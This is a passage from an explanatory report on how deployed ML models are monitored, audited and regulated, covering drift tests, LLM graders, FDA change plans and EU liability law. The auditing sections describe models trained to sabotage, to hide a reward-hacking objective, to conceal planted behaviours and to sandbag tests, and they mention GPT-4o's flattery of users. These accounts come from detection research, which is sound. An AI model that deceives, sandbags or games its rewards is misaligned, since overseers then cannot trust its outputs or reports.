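Repeated checks also increase the risk of false alarms. If nothing changes, an operator who runs a separate test each month at the 5 percent significance level has a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the operator looks at the results.

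One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets against the model. Suppose the model's normal error rate is 5 percent and the balance starts at $1. The balance doubles whenever a label shows that the model was wrong, and falls by about 5.3 percent whenever the model was right. At the normal error rate this is a fair game, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 is about 1. By Ville's inequality, a fair game that starts with $1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The operator can therefore check the balance after every case and raise an alarm at $20.

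If the error rate is 10 percent from the start, the balance reaches $20 after roughly 150 cases. But if the model works normally for 1,000 cases before the error rate rises to 10 percent, the balance first shrinks to almost nothing, and the monitor then needs nearly 1,000 more cases to reach $20. It can avoid much of this delay by holding back some of its money for later bets. With bets of this size, the monitor would usually miss a rise to 6 percent, because it loses money on average until the error rate is above about 7 percent.

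In 2021 Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed tracking a deployed model's risk, meaning its average error. Their method calculates a range for the risk that stays valid even when it is checked continuously. It raises an alarm when the lower end of the range in deployment exceeds the upper end of the range from the test data by more than a chosen tolerance. If the upper end from the test data is 6 percent and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the alarm is raised once the lower end in deployment exceeds 8 percent. Harmless changes in the inputs do not trigger it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that sequential tests of this type require true labels, either at once or after a delay.

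Conformal test martingales instead bet on whether new cases look unusual. For each new case, the monitor calculates the share of cases so far that are at least as unusual. If nothing has changed and ties are broken at random, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and bets against an even spread make no money on average. The operator can measure unusualness from the inputs alone, but then the test cannot detect concept shift when P(x) stays the same. With a measure that also uses the label, such as how little probability the model gave to the true outcome, the test can detect concept shift but has to wait for the label.

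Newer tests are designed to ignore harmless changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a weighted test by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shifts. When the test detects a harmful change, it also indicates whether the cause is concept shift or an extreme covariate shift. A test by Amoukou and colleagues needs no new labels because it uses a second model to estimate the first one's errors. This removes the wait for labels, but the second model has also learned from old data, so concept shift can make its estimates wrong too.

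The delay can be long. An insurer that labels 50 claims a month needs three months to collect 150 cases. If each label also takes six months to arrive, the alarm comes about nine months after the change.

An operator with few true labels can estimate a model's error rate more precisely by combining them with estimated labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses labels generated by a second model. Suppose the error rate on 10,000 new claims is 8 percent according to the generated labels. On 200 claims that also have true labels, the generated labels give an error rate of 7 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent. Adding this 3-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 11 percent for all the claims. The researchers prove a limit on false alarms that holds however bad the generated labels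 are, although poor ones make the estimate less precise. The 200 claims still have to be representative, so an insurer could not use only claims that its fraud model had flagged.

### What monitoring teams do

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Six groups tracked the distribution of their models' predictions, and five tracked the inputs at the moment of prediction. Three tracked accuracy, which they could do only when outcomes were available.

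This is more reasonable than it may sound, because the most common failures were faults in the data, which input monitoring detects well. One team noticed that its model was handling far fewer cases than usual and discovered that a feature from another system was arriving empty. But such checks miss some faults. Another team found only after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

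Teams found it harder to decide which changes mattered. One participant said that metrics "naturally go up or down", and teams often had to ask business analysts whether a sales campaign or a supply problem explained a change. Extensive monitoring also produced many false alarms, so one team reacts only when several signals change together, such as the share of missing values and the distribution of predictions. This reduces false alarms, but the team could miss a fault that affects only one signal.

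Misinterpreting drift can lead to retraining that makes a model worse. At one company, a temporary event affected the training data, and the retrained model adapted to it. When the event ended, the model's performance fell. Automatically retraining a model after every drift alarm would risk repeating this mistake.

Some teams also could not observe what would have happened without their own interventions. Two teams therefore made predictions for a small control group without acting on them. Two others could not do this because of regulation or the consequences of leaving problems untreated. Many teams relied on people to notice errors, and one participant said that "our colleagues are our monitoring tool." The study relies on staff reports from a small number of organizations, so it cannot show how common each practice is.

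*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. Changes in inputs and predictions were among the most frequently monitored properties, but only two sources monitored concept shift. Fifteen sources reported late or missing outcomes as a problem, and eight offered at least a partial remedy, usually a substitute measure.

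There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use. These figures describe publications, and a company may monitor its models better than it has disclosed. But an insurer that buys a monitoring tool will often have to find out for itself whether the tool detects real failures.

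Software now handles most detection and alerting, but people still do most of the investigation that follows. Finding the cause of a fault in a system with many connected parts was the most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources.

### Language models as graders

Because many chatbot answers never get a true label, operators often have a second language model grade them for correctness, relevance or safety. With agents, they may also have it grade the intermediate steps, because an agent can take unsafe or useless steps and still give a good final answer. Some tasks do provide quick outcomes. For example, operators can run tests on code that an agent writes.

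A grader makes errors too, and these can distort the results when bad answers are rare. Suppose 4 percent of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader flags 80 percent of the bad answers and 5 percent of the good ones. It flags 8 percent of all answers, twice the true rate, and 60 percent of the flagged answers are fine. An operator who knows the grader's error rates can work backward to the correct figure:

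(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

But the grader's error rates can change, because dataset shift affects the grader too. If an update changes the chatbot's style and the grader now flags 7 percent of good answers, the share of flagged answers rises to almost 10 percent, even though the chatbot is no worse. A change to the grader can have the same effect, so the operator should keep the grader's version fixed when comparing scores over time.

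In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 graded pairs of chatbot answers, it chose the same answer as people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that graders could favor longer answers or be influenced by the order of the answers. Agreement with people is a limited test of a grader, because people may prefer a wrong answer. A grader that favored flattery, as users initially did, could have approved the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

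Naveed and colleagues conclude that graders are still weakly evaluated, both for reliability across models, subjects and changing conditions and for agreement with users and experts. Of the 50 sources in their review that cover generative AI, 33 are websites for tools. One vendor says more than 4,000 teams use its product, but this does not show that the product finds real failures.

Naveed and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. The sample must be large to measure the grader's detection rate precisely. If 4 percent of answers are bad, 500 randomly chosen answers contain only about 20 bad ones. If the grader catches 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. The operator would also have to repeat the check after any update that changes the kinds of mistakes the chatbot makes.

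## What can an audit find that routine monitoring cannot?

Monitoring tracks measures that someone chose in advance. A customer of the health-cost algorithm could have checked the accuracy of its cost predictions every month without noticing that cost was the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues found that fault through, in effect, an audit, which is a separate investigation of a system against stated criteria.

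An auditor can also read individual cases that disappear in an average. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to openly sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two ordinary models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

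Auditors who accept the wrong criteria do no better than a monitoring system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that auditors choose their own measures and widen an investigation as they learn more. They also recommend writing down the planned tests beforehand, so that nobody can pick convenient results afterwards. An auditor can follow both recommendations by reporting unplanned discoveries separately, as leads that still need their own tests.

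### Matching the method to the fault

Outsiders can test a model on local data, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. This is a good way to find faults caused by differences between the developer's patients, records or labels and the user's.

Subgroup tests can reveal errors that are hard to see in an overall figure. When Wong and colleagues validated version 2 of the sepsis model, they also calculated its AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance was closely associated with how common sepsis was in a group. But subgroups often have too few cases to measure performance precisely. Of the 103,818 hospital encounters MetroHealth contributed, only 30 involved an Asian patient with sepsis. If a model caught 18 of those 30 cases, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be between 42 and 75 percent.

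An auditor can also replay logged cases by feeding stored inputs to another version of the model. This is a good way to find negative flips, and it can establish when a fault began if the operator has kept the old versions. Treutlein and colleagues took single steps from real programming sessions, had each of their models redo them, and used another model to grade the results. A replay shows only the next answer, because a user who got a different answer would have continued differently. It can also leave out whatever triggers the fault. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning occurred only after an hour's pause, so a replay that skipped the pauses would have missed it.

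Shadow running compares two versions on live cases. It is suited to finding faults that depend on current data, such as a feature that arrives late or in a new format. The health systems in Wong's study kept version 1 running silently after version 2 took over the alerts. This arrangement may favor the live version in the comparison, because the study's sepsis label depended on what staff ordered, and only version 2's alerts could prompt an order. However, the share of patients with sepsis stayed in line with earlier years, so the effect was probably small.

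Some faults appear only when people act on the outputs. A developer can look for these with a staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first. Before the release, the developer decides what result would make it restore the old version. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and 1 percent lead to a complaint. If 1 percent of users get the new version, the developer expects about 100 complaints from them on the first day. It could set the limit at 130, a number that chance alone would rarely produce. If the new version doubles the complaint rate, these users will make about 200 complaints, and the developer will withdraw it. The fault will have caused about 100 extra complaints, compared with 10,000 if everyone had received the new version that day.

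Setting the rule beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the developer still has to choose the right measure, and complaints would have been a poor measure of flattery because users enjoyed it at first. If the harm takes months to appear, the release will be complete before there is a useful result.

An investigator can also start from known harm and work back to the model's output. This is an efficient way to find missed cases of a kind nobody has thought of. In the first Michigan study, 100 randomly chosen hospitalizations would include about four sepsis cases that the model missed, while 100 hospitalizations with sepsis would include about 67. Someone who read those 67 records together might notice that many came from one ward or lacked the same test result. This method does not find false alarms, and it requires a record of the model's output at the time. It also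 covers only harm that somebody has recorded, so an insurer could not use it to find fraudulent claims that it had paid without question.

### Incident databases

A single hospital or company may see a particular kind of failure only once. Public incident databases collect such cases so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database had reached number 1,697 by September 2026. In one entry from that month, an AI tool used by an Australian patient's doctor to transcribe an appointment added a false claim of illegal drug use to her medical record. A clinic with a similar tool could search its own notes for made-up claims like this.

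Auditors can use such a collection of incidents to check whether they are looking for the right things. Brundage and colleagues compared their proposed list of risks with the 300 most recent incidents, and the list covered all of them except those that did very little harm or involved specialized systems, such as robotaxis.

The database relies mostly on press reports, so it cannot show how common each kind of failure is. A case appears only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and draws the attention of a journalist or official. When a failure is silent, usually no one notices the harm. Of the five incidents on the front page in mid-September 2026, four concerned people accused or convicted of using a tool to stalk, attack or humiliate someone. Only the false medical record was a wrong output that the user had not wanted.

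Entries can also be years late. One of the five covered the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant, which a local television station had reported in October 2022. A rise in the number of entries may therefore reflect more press interest or busier editors rather than worse systems.

### What each level of access reveals

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Each level gives auditors all the access of the one before, and more.

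| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Queries to several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safety documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
| Moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews, for months | Careless safety work, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
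| High | All weights, training data and relevant records, for years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the auditors' monitoring |
| Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

The January 2026 proposal gives very rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit and $1 million or more for a moderate one. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared. At that time, most outside evaluators had only the access available to the public.

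The table reflects expert judgment rather than measured detection rates, but the chatbot failures of 2025 support the general idea. Anyone who could send questions to GPT-4o could have detected its flattery. An auditor would have needed internal records or interviews to learn that testers had felt uneasy before the release. An auditor who examined the complete weights of Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the servers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about a whole company or system from the one part that the auditor examined.

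### Searching for planted faults

Researchers measure what auditors can find by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded its answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and nobody can repeat the search after learning the answer.

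Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that they could run repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals, and the last two abilities were key. It found the objective in 13 percent of runs. When the researchers combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent. If the runs had been independent, four would have been enough for a 43 percent chance of at least one success, so combining many should have helped more. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, so many runs may have gone wrong in the same way.

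A second agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviors, but it produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to review.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a wider range of faults. They planted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in four models that they trained in different ways. They also trained all 56 models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so a successful audit could still leave a company with nine false leads.

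| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model's answer must start with, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

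None of the three best tools requires access to the model's internals. Their advantage came from the helper model, which generated many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat. The honesty tool was harmful because it often produced reports of faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

On average, tools that use the model's internals helped only with the easiest group of models, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The models in this group had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker training against confession. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

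Auditors may still need deeper access to a model. For one model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16. For another model, which faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of such problems, but the agent failed to use this evidence. It asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. A more capable agent might do better. The experiment also did not include a search of training data, which had been very useful in the earlier experiment. In another 2025 experiment, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

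### Why planted faults are weaker evidence

People who search for a planted fault usually know it exists, while auditors of a real system don't know whether to keep looking. Researchers can also plant only faults they have thought of, and the health industry had not considered predicting cost a fault. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes its internals in a small, readable way, which may make the behavior easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training.

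Even so, experiments with planted faults give a rough idea of how much a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden fault. Suppose that 20 percent of new models have a serious hidden behavior and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If auditors find 58 percent of such behaviors, a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has one from 20 to about 10 percent. If they find only 22 percent, the probability falls to about 16 percent.

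Finding an unknown fault in a real model is better evidence of an auditor's skill than finding one designed for an experiment, but it does not show how many faults remain. Two teams that work independently can estimate this by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's faults. If its eight faults are also 40 percent of the total, there are 20 faults. The teams have found 14, so they have missed about six. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, which seems likely with hidden errors.

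### Can outsiders trust the result?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings from financial auditing. They recommend that auditors' pay never depend on the audit's result, that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

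Auditors in other fields may have to limit the share of their fees that comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. There are so few frontier developers that a specialized AI auditor could hardly meet such a limit. Many of the people with the right skills also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to find ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the audited company, and to create a public body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

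Another objection is that auditors may check paperwork instead of behavior. In a limited audit, they accept most of what the company tells them. Reading a well-written policy on server maintenance, for example, would not have shown them that Claude's requests were going to the wrong servers. Auditors can guard against this by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they tested is the one customers use. They still need to read the records, because testing a model does not show whether anyone at the company would act on a bad result.

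Updates can also make findings obsolete within days or weeks. An audit of Claude Code completed on March 3, 2026, would have been out of date the next day, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when these change significantly. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and do a new review after each major release or serious incident. Automated checks would cover daily changes.

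There is no agreement yet on what counts as a significant change. Frequent audits would also be expensive. By one estimate, limited audits of ten releases would cost a company $3 million to $6 million. Repeating the same tests automatically is cheaper, but running a fixed set of tests after every update is a form of monitoring and has the same weakness. Auditors would have to keep adding tests, and the company would have to agree not to train its models on them.

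Developers mostly decide how much access to give auditors. They have some good reasons for caution, since a thief could run stolen weights without any of the developer's safeguards. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or on locked-down computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the auditors' tests, but only with small systems that were not in production. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Voluntary access has already allowed government institutes in the UK and the US to find safety problems that developers then fixed before releasing the models.

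### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls for meeting them.

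The law also regulates auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions rules on access and on keeping the results. Developers can therefore no longer refuse to be audited, but they still hire the auditor.

The law is less helpful against the other objections. It requires developers to write and follow a safety framework, so an auditor might only confirm that a company has followed a weak one. A yearly audit will also miss many updates. Because the framework concerns catastrophic risks, an auditor could complete the required work without looking for everyday errors such as flattery or badly written code.

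At the federal level, audits depend on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pact with the White House that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the pact as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. If they meet that deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

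## What does the law require when a deployed system changes, and who is liable?

Like an audit, a regulator's approval rests on evidence about one version of a system. If the maker retrains the model, patients get a version that the regulator has not assessed. Requiring a new application for every change would prevent this, but a faulty version would then stay in use while the regulator reviewed its replacement.

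The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that in the US, the FDA generally requires a further submission, such as a new 510(k), when a maker needs to change a device already on the market. In 2019 the agency proposed letting makers describe future changes in their original application instead. Congress authorized these "predetermined change control plans" in 2022.

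### The FDA's change control plans

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the maker to describe the modifications it plans to make, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains that the protocol includes the results a new version has to achieve.

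Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also covers labeling, quality control and the changes that still need a new submission. RAPS (2024), the professional society for regulatory staff, reports that an earlier version of the guidance added a section on version control.

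*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", nor for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. *AEGIS* notes that AI devices on the market are generally locked, and that even changes within an authorized plan need controlled validation. Plans therefore suit a series of tested releases much better than a model whose parameters change with every patient.

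### One retraining under a plan

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, retrained it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). The test patients could not appear in the training data, and the new version could not do meaningfully worse than the old one in any of the subgroups checked.

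Now imagine a device that looks for wrist fractures in adults' X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners. The protocol requires a test on 2,000 patients, 600 of whom have a fracture:

| Measure | Requirement | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lowest plausible value above 87% | 90% | 93% (at least 91%) |
| Specificity | Lowest plausible value above 82% | 85% | 86% (at least 84%) |
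| Sensitivity for the 100 fracture patients over 75 | At most 3 points below the old version | 91% | 86% |

The new version is better overall but fails the third requirement, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker adds more X-rays of older patients to the training data and retrains the model, which then meets all three requirements when tested on a new set of patients. The maker can now update the labeling and release the new version without waiting for the FDA. If the maker also wanted the device to read children's X-rays, it would need a new submission, because the plan covers only adults.

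The third requirement is weaker than it looks because the test includes too few older patients. If the two versions disagree on 10 of the 100 older patients, chance alone could shift the measured difference by about six points in either direction. To rule out a loss of more than three points, the maker would need about 430 older patients with fractures, even if both versions did equally well on them.

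The plan also doesn't limit negative flips. A new version that finds 558 of the 600 fractures, compared with 540 for the old one, might find 38 additional fractures but miss 20 that the old version found.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the share of plans that reported each element the researchers looked for:

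| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Protocol for making them | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures come from FDA databases, so an element missing there may still appear in the maker's confidential application. Of the notification plans, 70 percent used changes to the labeling or instructions, but only 33 percent used a notice in the software itself, which a busy doctor is much more likely to see.

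Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that makers with different levels of experience could get a plan authorized, and conclude that there must be unidentified barriers. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models often enough to make a plan worthwhile.

### What the FDA has yet to settle

A plan does not cover a gradual decline in a locked model's performance. *AEGIS* points out that such a decline is not a reportable event in the US, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it.

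In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance covering AI devices throughout their life. The draft recommends how and when makers should describe their monitoring in an application (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). A monitoring plan would cover how the maker detects a change in performance, looks for its cause and releases a correction, according to Yoo and Bailey in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA had earlier put it on its lower-priority B-list, but finalizing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

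The FDA has also requested comments on how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in use. The request, open until December 1, 2025, covered performance measures, data sources and the signals that should trigger a closer look (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). In August 2026, the FDA raised similar questions about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in a discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

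On December 3, 2026, the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice (ECRI, 2026). It plans to analyze 12 months of data from US hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, but it will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027 (Yesil, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, 2026). Useful results are therefore unlikely before 2028. Meanwhile, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has advised buyers to work out how they would notice a failing device and who is allowed to switch it off (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

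### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* explains that this second kind includes many AI medical devices.

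The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write that the model will adapt to local patients while its sensitivity stays above 87 percent. It is unclear whether that would be enough or whether the provider would also have to specify the data, the training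 method and the results for each patient group.

Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life. An insurer or hospital that uses a system must also monitor it and inform the provider of risks.

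Providers must report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days for a death. For medical devices, most such reports fall under device law instead. These deadlines do little to expose a hidden error, because they begin only when someone notices the harm.

Ferrario and Hatherley point out that an update can stay within the limits of the original assessment and still change how far doctors should rely on the system. The Act gives no detailed rule for telling users about such updates. The wrist device's 20 lost fractures would probably be an example.

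A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so these change rules would not have required a new assessment of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. If one of these developers builds a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, on its own model, it will report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

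### Which dates apply now?

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, sets new dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules start for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
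| August 2, 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act's articles on monitoring and incidents have applied since August 2, 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define high risk start later, so the duties will probably have little practical effect until then. The requirements for medical devices may be reduced. By August 2, 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equal protection and the Act's requirements can be limited.

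Older systems get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a credit-scoring system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules. Once the design changes significantly, all of those rules apply to that system. This spares companies from redesigning products they have already sold, but it also gives them a reason not to update an aging model. The European Union does not explain whether a model that has retrained itself for three years still has the same design.

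### Liability for software that changes

The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation. An injured person in the EU can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, while the old rules still govern earlier ones. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

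The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

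Under the 1985 law, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates to a device keeps that control. A hospital that substantially modifies the device without the maker's consent and puts it back into service can become liable as a manufacturer.

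The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect, a causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

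A maker still has a defence if it can show that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while it was under the maker's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so it is not enough for the maker to show that its own staff did not know about the defect.

Much of the harm described so far falls outside the directive, which covers death, physical and psychological injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. A loan applicant rejected by a faulty model would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

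Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the new rules into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, although national courts must interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as they can. National rules will still differ. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for undiscoverable defects under the old directive, and the new one allows states to keep such exclusions.

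### A fault in year two, an injury in year nine

Suppose that on March 1, 2029, a hospital starts using a self-learning device that looks for tumors in scans. In October 2030, the device learns from a run of unusual patients and begins to miss a certain slow-growing tumor. It clears a patient's scan in January 2031. In November 2037, doctors find the tumor, which is now much harder to treat.

The maker cannot avoid liability just because the device worked properly when it was sold. The maker designed the device to learn and could have sent a correction at any time.

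Evidence may be the patient's biggest problem. The hospital may still have the scan, but the model has changed many times since 2031. The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, so unless other rules or the maker's own policy required more, nobody may be able to run the scan through the version that cleared it. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence it has, but if the maker deleted that version long ago, the court might not treat failure to produce it as a refusal. The patient could then ask the court to presume a defect because proving one is technically difficult, perhaps with evidence that the device missed similar tumors in other patients that year.

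The maker might argue that no one could have discovered the fault because missed tumors of this kind take years to show. This argument is weak if a radiologist can see the tumor on the 2031 scan, because having radiologists reread a random sample of cleared scans could have exposed the fault. The argument is stronger if no expert could have seen the tumor at the time, but then the device is also less clearly defective.

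The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The final limit is normally ten years after the product reached the market or entered service, but it rises to 25 years if the patient could not sue within ten because the injury was slow to appear.

| Situation | Final limit |
|---|---|
| Injury appears in November 2037 | March 1, 2039 |
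| Same injury, but the learning in October 2030 was a substantial modification | October 2040 |
| Injury first appears in 2040 | March 1, 2054 |

The patient in this case has only about 16 months to sue because the injury appeared within the first ten years. Someone whose tumor was discovered in 2040 would have the full three years. A court might interpret the exception generously for an injury that appears just before the ten-year limit, but the patient cannot rely on that.

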